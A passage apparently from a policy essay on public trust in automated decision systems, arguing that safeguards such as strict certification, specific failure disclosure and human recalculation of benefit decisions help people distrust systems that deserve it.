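Trust is a poor target because developers can raise it without improving the system, for example with a better interface or a sentence about human oversight. Average trust also doesn't show whether people rely more on good systems than on bad ones, which matters most. In Jones and colleagues' figures, people followed the right and wrong advisers 44% of the time on average with feedback and 43% without it, so a survey of average trust would have found almost no difference between the groups. Yet people with feedback followed the right adviser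 46 points more often than the wrong one, while people without it followed the wrong adviser at least as often as the right one.

Safeguards should therefore aim to widen that gap by making it possible to distrust systems that deserve distrust. A strict certificate does this in addition to raising trust in the systems that pass. If every system in the earlier example had applied to the strict certifier, a system that failed would have only about a 5% chance of being sound.

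Publicising failures can turn people against good systems too, as happened when participants judged Kentucky's algorithm by Arkansas's. This gives honest developers a reason to oppose disclosure. Officials can reduce the harm by naming the product and version that failed, and saying which other agencies use it and which do not. Hiding the failure would protect the good systems' reputation but leave people exposed to the bad one.

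People also need a way to act on their distrust. A chatbot user who doubts a medical answer can look it up or ask a doctor, but a claimant who doubts a benefits system's decision may have to accept it or go without. A warning that the system may be wrong helps her only if she can have a person recalculate the payment and can keep receiving money in the meantime.
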